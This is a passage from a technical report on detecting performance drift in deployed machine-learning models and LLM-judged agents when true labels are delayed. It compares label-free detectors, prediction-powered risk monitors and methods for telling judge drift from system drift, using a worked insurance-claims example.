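| Identical claims are as likely as before to deserve payment | Reweighting old error rates to the new mix of claims | Only whether old labelled claims cover the new types |
| Honest and fraudulent claims each look as before | Estimating how common fraud is now | Whether the new claims fit a mixture of the two old groups |
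| The judge flags wrong and right decisions at the old rates | Converting the flag rate into an error rate | Whether it still grades old labelled decisions the same way, and whether the flag rate lies between f and h |
| Three judges make independent mistakes | Estimating the judges' accuracy and the error rate together | Almost nothing from the three judges alone |

Regrading old decisions can reveal a change in the judge, but it can't show how well the judge handles new kinds of claim. Collecting more old labels doesn't solve this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) notes that a larger calibration sample makes the estimate more precise, but that the estimate still depends on the assumption that the judge's accuracy carries over to the new cases.

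*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, recommends checking samples of flagged and unflagged cases against their labels once these arrive, and recalibrating the proxy as the system changes. With a 60-day label delay, the newest calibration describes the judge as it was 60 days ago. If f has risen by 0.053 points a day since then while the agent's error rate stayed at 5%, the corrected estimate is 11%, the same estimate the operator would see after 60 days of the real drift.

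## Experiments with detectors that use no labels

No label-free detector can detect a shift that changes only the outcomes, so designers have to assume some link between the error rate and a proxy that can be measured without labels. The main designs use predicted errors, disagreement between models or the system's own confidence as the proxy. They often do well in tests that fit their assumptions.

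### Predicting the system's errors

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor, which needs labels, by training a second model to predict the main model's errors from the inputs alone. Predicting errors can be easier than predicting outcomes, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of case that the main model handles badly.

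The simplest method would be to put the predicted errors into the monitor as if they were real, but any bias in the predictions would then distort the result. Amoukou and colleagues instead count the cases whose predicted error is above a threshold. They choose the threshold using labelled cases from before deployment:

1. Calculate the actual and predicted error for each case.
2. Try many pairs of thresholds, q and q̂. An actual error above q counts as large, and the monitor flags any case with a predicted error above q̂.
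3. Reject every pair for which 20% or more of the flagged cases have no large error.
4. From the remaining pairs, choose the one that flags the greatest share of the large errors.

The experiments used data about house prices, bike rentals, home-equity credit and health. The estimators were poor by the usual standard, since their R², the share of the variation in errors that they explained, was consistently below 0.3. Yet the chosen thresholds flagged between 40% and 90% of the large errors, and the share of mistaken flags usually stayed below 25% after the data shifted.

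This is possible because the estimator only has to put most cases in the right order. Suppose the actual errors are between 0 and 5 on easy cases and between 5 and 50 on hard ones. An estimator that predicts 2 for every easy case and 3 for every hard one gets the sizes badly wrong, but a threshold of 2.5 separates the two groups perfectly. The 40% to 90% range is the share of individual large errors that the estimator flags, not the probability that the monitor detects a shift.

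The false-alarm guarantee depends on what the paper calls Assumption 4.1. Let E be the actual error, P₀ the original distribution and P_k the distribution at step k. The assumption is that, at every time t,

average over k ≤ t of P_k(flagged and E ≤ q) ≤ P₀(flagged and E ≤ q).

The method assumes that mistaken flags do not make up a larger share of all cases than they did before deployment. The operator can then subtract the pre-deployment share of mistaken flags from the current share of flagged cases to get a minimum for the current share of large errors. As in Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, the alarm sounds when this minimum clearly exceeds the original share of large errors plus a tolerance. If the assumption holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays within a chosen limit, but the theorem does not guarantee that the method will detect a real increase in large errors.

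In the claims example, suppose the error rate is 5% and the estimator flags 3.6% of claims. Of all claims, 3% are wrong and flagged, and 0.6% are right but flagged. The calculated minimum is only 3% because the estimator misses two fifths of the errors. If it keeps flagging the same proportions of right and wrong decisions, the error rate must reach about 8.4% before the minimum passes 5%, however much data the operator collects.

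Amoukou and colleagues therefore propose a more sensitive version, which would compare the minimum with 3% instead of 5%. Its guarantee covers only errors that the estimator flags. If the estimator started flagging 80% of errors instead of 60%, the share of claims that are both wrong and flagged would rise from 3% to 4%. The alarm could then sound even though the agent was no worse and Assumption 4.1 still held.

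They used the sensitive version for their main experiments. To create shifts, they removed some groups from the main model's training data, such as 80% of the cases above the median of one feature, then gradually brought those groups back in the monitored stream. Across about 7,300 such shifts, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

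A shift counted as harmful if the same test, run on the true errors, would have raised an alarm. The 83% therefore measures what the monitor loses by not having labels, and shifts that the test with labels also missed don't count against the monitor. The set-up also helped the estimator. Amoukou and colleagues describe removing groups only from the training data, so the estimator could apparently learn from the calibration data which groups the model handled badly. An insurer facing a new kind of claim would have no examples of it for the estimator to learn from.

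They also used US census data to test models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained a model for each state on data from 2014 and applied it to other states and later years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. On average, the alarm came about 430 observations after the switch to the new data. Averaging the predicted errors detected only 1% of the harmful shifts.

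Assumption 4.1 held in only about half of these tests. When it failed, the share of mistaken flags usually exceeded the old share by less than one percentage point. This excess is small if large errors make up a third of all cases, but it could cause a false alarm for an agent with a 5% error rate.

### Disagreement between models

Many models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, where the training data does not determine the answer. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this disagreement as a proxy for model failure in their D3M method.

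D3M replaces the last layer of a neural network with a Bayesian one, which gives a probability distribution over the network's output scores instead of a single set of scores. Sampling from this distribution produces many alternative sets of answers at little cost. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of m unlabelled inputs from held-out data that resemble the training data.
2. Sample K alternative sets of answers and calculate how often each one differs from the model's usual answers.
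3. Record the highest of these K disagreement rates.
4. Repeat this for many batches to build a reference distribution.
5. After deployment, calculate the same maximum for each new batch of m inputs, and raise an alarm if it reaches the top α of the reference distribution.

If nothing has changed, each batch causes a false alarm with probability of about α. Nguyen and colleagues used α = 10% in most of their tests. An insurer that tested one batch a day at that level would get a false alarm every ten days on average.

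Unlike Amoukou and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues also offer a guarantee of detection. Their sample-complexity bounds give a number of unlabelled inputs that is enough to detect a harmful shift with high probability, and a related result limits alarms about harmless shifts. Both results require assumptions about the shift and about how the true labels arise. On the project's website, they explain that disagreement is a suitable signal if the decline in performance comes from a shift in the inputs.

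They tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. One model diagnosed heart disease at hospitals other than those it had learned from. Another classified photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection built to resemble the original test set, and a third looked for cancer in tissue slides from a different hospital. The table gives the share of batches that caused an alarm, for batches of 10 and 50 inputs:

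| Detector | Heart disease, 10 / 50 | Photographs, 10 / 50 | Tissue slides, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% / 69% | 40% / 74% | 89% / 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 24% / 82% | 37% / 83% | 97% / 96% |
| Classifier trained to tell old inputs from new | 15% / 98% | 3% / 4% | 11% / 59% |

On the photographs, the classifier that compared inputs raised alarms less often than the 10% expected by chance, while both disagreement methods found most of the shifts with 50 images. D3M was much less consistent than the other methods. On the heart data, its detection rate with 50 patients had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. With 20 patients, its average detection rate was only 25%. The D3M averages include only runs that kept false alarms on unchanged data below 10%. An operator could apply the same check before deployment, but the averages don't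 show how well an unchecked run would perform.

The hospital data came from GEMINI, a collection of records from general internal medicine wards. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on later half-year periods and found almost no loss of accuracy. D3M rarely raised an alarm over these periods, but methods that measured changes in the inputs often did. To create a harmful shift artificially, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with a growing share of patients over 85. D3M's detection rate rose with that share.

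Disagreement can also cause false alarms. Detectron trains a new classifier to match the original on old data while disagreeing with it as much as possible on new data. Amoukou and colleagues point out that such a classifier may exist even if the original is still right about every new case. In their comparison on health data, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts given the full stream, while their own monitor detected 74%. However, 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, compared with 4% of their monitor's. Detectron also raised an alarm in 66% of streams after only 100 observations, before any shift had begun. The set-up may explain some of these false alarms. Detectron uses the training data as its reference, and Amoukou and colleagues had removed groups from those data, so even the early stream may have differed from the reference.

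D3M compares each batch with a fixed reference, so a long calm period does not dilute the signal of a slow drift. But it judges each batch separately and discards the evidence from earlier ones, as the control charts before CUSUM did. An operator could accumulate that evidence by feeding the daily disagreement rate into a CUSUM or an e-detector. D3M also needs access to the model's last layer. Nguyen and colleagues note that it does not yet work for classifiers built by prompting a language model, so the insurer could not apply D3M to an agent it can reach only through a provider's service.

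### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE), which the open-source project NannyML offers, uses the system's stated confidence to estimate its accuracy. A decision made with 92% confidence counts as having an 8% chance of being wrong. If the claims agent decides half its claims with 98% confidence and half with 92%, the estimated error rate is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 8% = 5%.

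The estimate is right if the agent is calibrated, meaning that 92% of the decisions it makes with 92% confidence are correct, and the same holds at every other confidence level. But calibration can fail when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose half the decisions made with 92% confidence are on roof claims, where the agent is right 96% of the time, and half are on medical claims, where it is right 88% of the time. If medical claims replace the roof claims, the agent's error rate in this group rises to 12%, but the estimate stays at 8%.

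According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), standard calibration methods assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration data, which is false when the inputs shift. Reweighting the old labelled cases to match the new mix of inputs can correct this. But if the change in the mix is unknown and can take any form, no guarantee is possible without assumptions about the data, according to *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020).

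Reweighting doesn't help with concept shift. After the court ruling in the earlier example, CBPE would still estimate an error rate of 5%. Solozobov notes that the method usually overestimates performance after such a shift, which is when an operator most needs an accurate figure. Some related methods may handle slow change better. Solozobov cites 2025 work by Koebler and colleagues in which estimates based on uncertainty can remain reliable if the shift happens in small, smooth steps.

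Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, tested a simple monitor of this kind, which used the model's uncertainty in place of its actual loss. They gradually added more noise to photographs until the model's performance fell below the acceptable level. The monitor missed the decline in all but one case. Unlike CBPE, it did not first correct the model's confidence, so the result is only indirect evidence about CBPE.

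### Models that adapt during use

Schirmer and colleagues designed a monitor for models that keep changing after deployment. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts its parameters to each new batch of inputs without labels. A common method, TENT, does this by making the model's answers more confident. This can preserve accuracy for a while when the inputs shift, but it also makes raw confidence a poor indicator of accuracy. In the worst case, the model collapses and gives the same answer to every input.

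The monitor uses uncertainty, defined as one minus the model's confidence in its top answer. Uncertainty only has to separate likely errors from likely successes, which is a much weaker requirement than calibration. After every update, the monitor runs the new model on the same 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment and chooses a new threshold λ that best balances catching errors and avoiding mistaken flags.

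When each decision is simply right or wrong, the error rate is

P(wrong) = P(flagged) − P(flagged and right) + P(not flagged and wrong).

Amoukou and colleagues ignore the last term and assume that the second does not grow. Schirmer and colleagues allow mistaken flags to increase, but by no more than the share of errors that the monitor misses. In the claims example, the estimator misses errors on 2% of claims, so mistaken flags could rise from 0.6% to 2.6% of claims and the calculated minimum for the error rate would still be valid.

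If the assumption holds, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen limit (20% in the experiments). The guarantee again covers only false alarms. Under the same assumption, the monitor can never raise an alarm earlier than the version that uses labels as they arrive.

When noise increased gradually, the label-free monitor closely followed the labelled one. In further tests with four adaptation methods, it raised no alarm on unchanged photographs and raised one within 25 steps when the noise was severe from the start. It also detected a decline in a classifier's performance on school yearbook portraits from later years. On satellite images, errors rose steadily but stayed within the five-point tolerance, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm.

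Schirmer and colleagues also made a model collapse by setting its learning rate far too high. The monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards, even though it relied on the broken model's outputs, probably because of its threshold. A model that gives every image the same answer is also wrong about most of the 1,000 labelled images, so the best threshold then flags nearly everything. So some of the monitor's information comes from rerunning the model on old labelled cases.

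The results still depended on the choice of proxy. For methods that adapt only the model's last layer, uncertainty initially varied too little between images, and the alarm failed under severe noise. The distance from each image to the nearest typical example of a class worked better. The assumption held in most tests, but it failed throughout for an unadapted model under severe noise, and checking it requires labels from the monitored stream. Schirmer and colleagues warn that the delay may be too long where late detection is harmful, and suggest a guarantee on the average run length instead.

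### What each guarantee covers

| Method | What has to hold | Guarantee on false alarms | Guarantee of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoukou and colleagues, original version | Mistaken flags are no more common than before | Limits the chance of ever raising one | None |
| Amoukou and colleagues, sensitive version | The same | The same, but only for errors the estimator flags | None |
| D3M | The decline comes from the inputs, with further conditions on the shift and the labels | Limits the chance for each batch | Yes, with enough inputs |
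| CBPE | Confidence stays calibrated | None, since it gives an estimate and not an alarm | None |
| Schirmer and colleagues | Any increase in mistaken flags is no larger than the share of missed errors | Limits the chance of ever raising one | None |

The monitors of Amoukou and colleagues and of Schirmer and colleagues both average over the whole period since monitoring began, so a long calm period masks a gradual drift, as it does with Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor.

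### Card fraud with a simulated blind period

Financial firms often monitor inputs and scores. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) describe a detector from American Express that applies classical control charts to very large datasets without labels. They report that it detects more shifts than earlier methods when computing power is limited.

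Solozobov tested what such signals can miss, using about 590,000 card transactions over 182 days. The first 30 days served as a reference, and the next 150 were split into five monitoring windows. The signals were the spread of the classifier's scores, the spread of 52 input features and the classifier's uncertainty. Solozobov combined these with the age and completeness of the labels into a single score between 0 and 1. A low score means the operator has little reliable evidence about the system.

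The table shows three injected shifts, each growing from window to window. F1 combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of frauds caught, and a perfect score is 1.

| Injected shift | F1 in first and last window | Windows in which the proxies detected it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.178, 0.142 | Not applicable |
| Noise added to three features | 0.179, 0.123 | 5 of 5 |
| Noise added and labels changed | 0.171, 0.041 | 5 of 5 |
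| Labels changed, features untouched | 0.162, 0.008 | 0 of 5 |

The detection rates of 100% and 0% are therefore each based on five windows. A shift counted as detected if the combined score was more than 0.05 below its value for the same window without the shift. A real operator has no copy of the data without the shift to compare against. The score also fell from 0.751 to 0.294 with no injected shift, mainly because labels became older and scarcer. An alarm set at 0.5 would have sounded in the fourth window even without an injected shift, and Solozobov reports no false-alarm rate for the detection rule.

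In the first window, the added noise barely changed F1, so the shift the proxies detected was harmless. The noise had already pushed the feature signal to its worst possible value, so the experiment can't show how small a shift the proxies could detect.

The result was zero because Solozobov relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate without changing the features, so the proxies received exactly the same data as in the run without a shift. Relabelling also reduced the recorded fraud rate from 3.6% to 0.2%. Real fraudsters might instead keep the fraud rate steady while moving fraud into transactions with low scores.

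The blind periods of 30 to 180 days come from a separate calculation, in which the combined score declines according to formulas chosen in advance. Without drift, the score falls below 0.5 after about 32 days and reaches 0.418 by day 60. With the label change, it reaches 0.242 by day 60. These figures show how quickly the formulas discount old evidence, not how quickly a fraud detector gets worse.

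### A gradual decline with unchanged inputs

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* gives a more gradual example. It uses a survey of mental health among technology workers and a classifier that predicts whether a person has sought treatment. The classifier relies heavily on whether people say their mental health interferes with their work. In the simulation, people keep reporting this as before, but its power to predict treatment falls by up to half over 20 small steps.

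The classifier's precision started at 0.78 and dropped below 0.70 when the relationship had weakened by roughly 35%, although this point varied between about 21% and 44% in repeated simulations. Three kinds of monitor compared the inputs with the original data. One, which reconstructed each case from a few main patterns, never raised an alarm. Statistical tests on the most influential features showed no significant change.

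The remaining monitor measured the largest change in any of 22 features and raised an alert at 14 of the 21 points checked. These were false alarms about the inputs, because the simulation never changed how the inputs arise. With so many features and only a few hundred cases at each point, one feature often crossed the threshold by chance. The alerts began when the relationship had weakened by only 5%, well before precision had clearly fallen.

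The experiment tested only input monitors, but the impossibility proof implies that monitoring the error estimates, disagreement or confidence of fixed models would work no better in this setting.

The simulation may be more useful before deployment. Weakening the links between treatment and four other influential features by the same amount did not lower precision persistently below 0.70. When a few labels become available, an operator who knew this could first check the relationship that matters most.

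### Slow and sudden drift

Benchmarks use the word "gradual" more narrowly than this report does. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls a drift gradual if old and new patterns coexist and the share of the new one grows, and incremental if a single pattern changes continuously. For example, a growing number of forged medical bills would be a gradual drift, while a steady rise in the price of every repair would be an incremental one. A label-free detector may find the forged bills sooner, because each can look unusual from the first day, whereas a small rise in every price makes no single claim stand out. The framework covers abrupt and gradual drift but not incremental drift.

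*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) compared ten detectors, including CUSUM, on 16 datasets. The detectors generally did worse on gradual drift than on abrupt drift. All of them monitored a classifier's errors and received every label immediately, so they did worse because the early evidence was weak, not because labels were missing.

The scoring may exaggerate the difference. Iovine and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if it came within a fixed number of observations after the drift began. They counted a later alarm as false and the drift as missed, even if the slow change had only just become large enough to detect. They also used each detector's default settings.

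The results depend heavily on the classifier that supplies the errors. When CUSUM monitored a simple classifier on one stream with gradual drift, it missed 60% of the changes and took about 2,860 observations to detect the others. With a classifier that adapts to new data, it missed 30% and took about 840 observations, but false alarms became about three times as frequent.

Solozobov cites a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues that tested detectors that use no labels in more than 2,700 experimental configurations. No detector was best for every type and speed of drift, so an insurer that chooses a detector because it did well on abrupt shifts has little reason to expect it to do as well on slow ones.

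### What injected drift can show about real drift

Injecting a drift lets researchers count missed changes and false alarms, and also isolate the cause of a detector's failure. In the fraud and mental-health experiments, the proxies failed because the inputs stayed the same.

But the result depends largely on what is injected. Adding noise to the features always gives a feature monitor something to detect, while changing only the labels gives it nothing. Neither experiment can show how often real concept shifts leave the inputs unchanged. A new fraud technique, for example, might also change the timing or size of payments, which a proxy could detect.

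Tests on natural data suggest that tests with artificial shifts can be too easy. The monitor of Amoukou and colleagues detected 83% of harmful shifts when they created the shifts by removing groups from the training data, but only 48% when the new data came from census records for other states and years. The tasks also differed, so the type of shift may not explain the whole gap. Even the census test had artificial timing, because the stream switched to the new population at observation 3,300, whereas a state's workforce changes over years.

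Harmful drift that is both natural and gradual is rare in these experiments. The hospital records changed over time, but the model lost little accuracy, and the errors on satellite images stayed within the tolerance. The clearest exception is the yearbook portraits, where the classifier became less accurate on later years and the monitor detected the decline. That result comes from one image task, with a model that the monitor could rerun on old labelled cases after every update.

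## Experiments that combine proxies with a few true labels

Label-free monitors work only while the assumed relationship between the proxy and the error rate holds, and checking that requires labels. An operator who can get a few labels quickly can use them to correct the proxy instead.

### Correcting a proxy with a small labelled sample

Suppose an LLM judge grades all 1,000 of a day's claims, and the insurer pays experienced adjusters to decide a random 100 of them again the same day. For now, we treat the adjusters' decisions as true labels. The judge flags 126 of the 900 unreviewed claims, or 14%. Among the 100 reviewed claims it flags 15, but the adjusters find only 9 mistakes, so its flag rate is six percentage points above the error rate. The estimated error rate for the day is therefore 14% − 6% = 8%.

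This method is called prediction-powered estimation. The Rogan–Gladen correction relies on old measurements of how often the judge flags right and wrong decisions, so it fails if those rates change. In prediction-powered estimation, a judge that becomes harsher flags more of both the labelled and unlabelled claims, and the two increases cancel out on average. The estimate is unbiased with any judge, even one that flags claims at random.

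A poor judge does add noise, however. Suppose the true error rate is 8% and the judge flags 60% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones, as in the earlier examples. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, while the adjusters' 100 reviews on their own have one of 2.7. The remedy is to give the judge's flags a weight, η:

estimate = error rate in reviewed claims + η × (flag rate in unreviewed claims − flag rate in reviewed claims).

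Setting η = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting η = 0 leaves out the judge. The best weight for this judge is about 0.28, which lowers the standard error to 2.5 points, the same as if the adjusters had reviewed 116 claims without the judge. A judge that flagged 90% of wrong decisions and only 2% of right ones would make the 100 reviews as precise as about 266 reviews without a judge.

### A risk monitor that uses both

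Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, put this estimate into Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor. At each step t, the operator has n labelled items and N unlabelled ones. A second model predicts a label for every item. Write ℓ for the monitored system's loss against the true label and ℓ̃ for its loss against the predicted one. The estimated risk at step t is

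R̂ₜ = ηₜ × (average ℓ̃ over the N unlabelled items) + average of (ℓ − ηₜℓ̃) over the n labelled items.

The operator must choose ηₜ using only data from before step t. The two ℓ̃ terms then cancel in expectation, so the expected value of R̂ₜ is the true risk. Averaging these estimates over all steps gives an unbiased estimate of the running risk.

The alarm works as it does in the original monitor, and Zhang and colleagues prove the same limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The limit holds for any model used to predict the labels.

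Better predictions make the alarm sound earlier, but weak ones can delay it. An ordinary loss stays between 0 and 1, while the estimate can range from −η to 1 + η, and this wider range loosens the confidence bound. The predictions therefore have to reduce the noise enough to offset the looser bound. Zhang and colleagues recalculate η from the previous 60 steps, so that the monitor relies less on a predictor that has not been helping.

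The main experiments used one labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones at each step, and limited the probability of a false alarm to 25%. The image test gradually added noise to photographs. In the language-model test, a small model answered questions from several benchmarks, and from step 200 the stream included harder questions that a larger model had also failed.

| Test | Running risk passes the tolerance | Alarm with labels and predictions | Alarm with labels only |
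|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Language model | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

The predictions shortened the delay by a fifth on the photographs and about an eighth on the questions. Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor raised no alarm on the photographs. The monitored image classifier could also serve as its own predictor. In a version of the test that used a different loss, the alarm then came at step 760 instead of 790.

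The choice of predictor mattered more for the language model. The average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with a three-billion-parameter model. Fixing the smaller model's weight at 1 delayed the alarm to step 528, so its predictions were almost useless at that weight.

Part of the delay is unrelated to labels. The hard questions began at step 200, but the running risk took another 80 steps to pass the tolerance because, as in the original monitor, it also averages in the earlier calm period.

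### Why the labels must be current and random

Zhang and colleagues' guarantee, which they call assumption-free, requires the operator to obtain a label for at least one item at every step, and the labelled items must be a random sample of that step's items.

An appendix to their paper covers the case where labels come only at every k-th step. For the steps in between, they again need Schirmer and colleagues' assumption that any increase in mistaken flags is no larger than the share of errors the monitor misses. In their test on photographs, the combined method still beat the monitor that used only the labels, but its guarantee depends on that assumption, which the operator can't check at the unlabelled steps. As labels become rarer, the method turns into a label-free monitor.

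Labels that are 60 days old don't meet the requirement either, because they can't show whether the agent or the judge has changed since. Suppose the agent's error rate was 5% two months ago and the judge flagged 12.5% of decisions, so the correction is −7.5 points. Today the judge flags 15.5%, and the old correction gives an estimated error rate of 8%. If the judge has stayed the same, the true error rate is 11%. But if the judge now flags 13.2% of correct decisions instead of 10%, the true error rate is still 5%.

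An insurer can get current labels by paying adjusters to review claims. If they review 100 random claims a day, a CUSUM on their findings detects a jump from 5% to 8% after about seven days, when set to average 1,000 days between false alarms. A CUSUM on the judge's flags for all 1,000 claims takes about six days. The first-order formula, which gave 14 days for the judge's flags, overstates both delays. The reviews are nearly as fast as the flags, and they still work if the judge's accuracy changes. Adding the judge's flags to the reviews through prediction-powered estimation would save only about a day.

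Some true labels can't be bought. A lender can't pay anyone to find out today whether a borrower will default next year, and an expert's opinion about the borrower is only another proxy. The adjusters' judgements are also only proxies if a well-staged fraud deceives them as easily as it deceives the agent.

### Labels that arrive early for a reason

The labels that arrive first are often unrepresentative. Suppose 80 of the day's 1,000 decisions are wrong, and within a week customers complain about 20 of the wrong decisions and 5 of the right ones. The error rate among these 25 decisions is 80%, but the judge flags only about half of them, so the correction would add 30 points. The estimated error rate would then be 44%, when the true rate is 8%.

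Choosing which claims to review can cause the same bias. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose the best version of a service when an LLM judge scores every case and humans audit some of them. The paper proves that if the judge's score influences which cases humans audit, a simple average of the audited cases can stay wrong no matter how many they audit.

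This bias has a remedy, because the operator knows each case's probability of an audit. Suppose the insurer reviews half of the 140 flagged claims and one in 16 of the 860 unflagged ones. On average, the adjusters find 24 mistakes among 70 flagged claims and two among 54 unflagged ones, a raw error rate of 21%. Each flagged claim stands for two claims and each unflagged one for 16, so the estimated number of mistakes is

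24 × 2 + 2 × 16 = 80,

which is the correct 8%. Ao and colleagues apply the same weights to the difference between the human's score and the judge's, which makes their estimate a prediction-powered one. The decision to audit may depend only on what is visible at the time, and every kind of case must have at least some minimum probability of an audit. If that minimum is very small, a single unusual case can have an enormous weight.

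Auditing most often where the judge's errors are typically largest gives the most precise estimates. In a test on customer-support tickets, the method chose the best model in all 40 trials and cut the cost of audits by 90%. The guarantee still holds if audit results arrive late, and the decision takes longer by at most the maximum audit delay.

Complaints are harder to correct for bias because nobody knows how likely each case is to produce one, and that likelihood depends on whether the decision was wrong. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) distinguishes delays by their cause. If neither the delay nor the choice of labelled cases depends on the system's decisions or on the outcomes, the measured performance is out of date but not biased. Bias arises when, for example, a lender sees repayment outcomes only for the borrowers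 it approved.

One method fills in each missing label with the classifier's probability for each outcome, recalibrated on the labels that have already arrived. This can correct for a lender's choice of whom to approve if the lender also approves a few borrowers it would normally reject. But if one outcome takes longer to confirm than the other, the early labels contain too many cases of the faster one, which biases the recalibration towards it. In tests on real data, the method recovered the classifier's recall in some settings, but only partly corrected the estimate of its precision.

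Advertisers have a similar problem, since a click may lead to a purchase weeks later. *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) calls a click a "fake negative" if it is counted as a failure only because the purchase hasn't happened yet. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) describes a 2020 method by Yasui and colleagues that weights each training example to make up for these missing purchases. Two additional models estimate the weights from each click's features and age.

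*Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) tested such weighting on about 16 million advertising clicks with delays of up to 30 days. A classifier trained only on early purchases scored about two points lower on AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, than one trained on the final outcomes. Weighting by the probability that an outcome had already arrived closed part of this gap.

The same idea works for monitoring if the pattern of delays is stable. Suppose investigators have usually found 40% of the agent's mistakes within ten days. If they find 20 of one day's mistakes in that time, the estimated total is 20 / 0.4 = 50, or 5% of claims. But if they speed up and find 64% of those 50 mistakes in ten days, the count is 32 and the estimate rises to 32 / 0.4 = 80, although the agent is no worse. A new kind of mistake that takes longer to discover would make the agent look better than it is.

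Guarantees on false alarms need a similar condition. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that one kind of betting monitor remains valid with late labels if the delays are unrelated to the outcomes and the operator fixes the stake before each batch of labels arrives. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) requires the operator to choose cases for labelling uniformly at random, without regard to labels that haven't arrived. Labels that come from complaints don't meet either paper's condition.

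### An early ensemble for late labels

Before these methods existed, Xu and Klabjan combined late labels and proxies by voting. Their 2020 detector tracks six signals. Two, the error rate and the size of the model's gradients, use delayed labels. The other four measure the model's uncertainty and three kinds of change in the inputs. The detector raises an alarm if the delayed error rate triggers one, or if at least three of the other five signals do.

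One experiment tested a detector on a stream of handwritten digits in batches of 64. The stream had nine sudden changes in which digits from a second collection appeared. When labels arrived after an average of two batches, the detector missed one change and took an average of 24 batches to detect the others. When the average lag was ten batches, it missed two changes and took about 29 batches to detect the rest.

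Detection slowed only slightly with the longer lag, which looks encouraging, but even that lag was much shorter than the detection delay. The changes also altered the inputs, so the proxies had something to detect. Removing the delayed error rate reduced the system's accuracy more than removing any other signal did. The voting rule does not guarantee a limit on false alarms.

### When the judge itself changes

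Human reviews are expensive, so many operators use a strong LLM judge as the source of "true" labels. But a provider may update the judge without telling its users. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a monitor designed to distinguish a fall in scores caused by the system from one caused by the judge.

In the main monitor, a cheap judge scores every item and a strong judge scores a random sample of them. The monitor combines the two sets of scores in an e-process, the running measure of evidence used in betting tests, and raises an alarm if average quality has fallen by more than a small allowance.

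The second part is an anchor set, a collection of items that humans have already graded. After every few new items, the current strong judge scores a randomly chosen anchor again. Another e-process tests whether the average gap between the judge's scores and the human grades has changed since monitoring began. The anchors and their human grades never change, so a decline in the monitored system can't affect this gap.

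The verdict depends on the order of the alarms:

- If only the anchors raise an alarm, the verdict is that the judge changed.
- If the main monitor raises an alarm and the anchors have already done so, or do so within the next W items, the verdict is again the judge.
- If the anchors stay quiet for W items after the main alarm, the verdict is that the system changed.

The waiting period W, called the guard window, is necessary because a harsher judge also lowers the main scores and may set off the main alarm first. A longer window delays the conclusion that the system is at fault, but the probability of ever blaming an unchanged judge stays within a chosen limit, which was 10% in the experiments.

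### Results for real changes of judge

Li tested the monitor on ratings of AI assistants' answers and on ratings of summaries. Each stream had 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300. The strong judge scored 30% of the items, and it rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

One change replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher scores. In another, the same model received a stricter grading prompt. The table shows how often the verdict was the judge:

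| Change to the strong judge | Answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| New version | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt, guard window of 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt, guard window of 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The monitor never wrongly flagged the system when the judge changed to a new version. Li acknowledges that this was an easy test, because the main monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. The stricter prompt is a better test because it lowered the main scores.

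In 60 of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the system had also become worse. Li still counts "judge" as the correct verdict in these runs because the main alarm can't be trusted after a change of judge. An operator who took that verdict to mean that the system was healthy would have been wrong in those 60 runs.

The anchors also have to reveal a change in the judge faster than the main monitor reacts to it. With only 50 anchors and one new score every 20 items, the monitor attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the system. It detected the new version in only 7% of runs.

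Li then compared three detectors on the same anchor scores. The z-test, which Li describes as the usual industry practice, tests after every new score whether the recent average gap differs from the original one at the 5% level. Li set the threshold for Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, using separate streams without drift.

| Detector | False alarms without drift (answers / summaries) | New version detected (answers / summaries) |
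|---|---|---|
| Repeated z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% |

The z-test fails for the same reason as a daily 5% test on claims. In 16 of the 60 runs on answers, it raised an alarm before the judge had changed. The e-process apparently did so in two, which would explain why the table gives 97% even though all 60 verdicts in that experiment were "judge".

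### Drift confined to one topic

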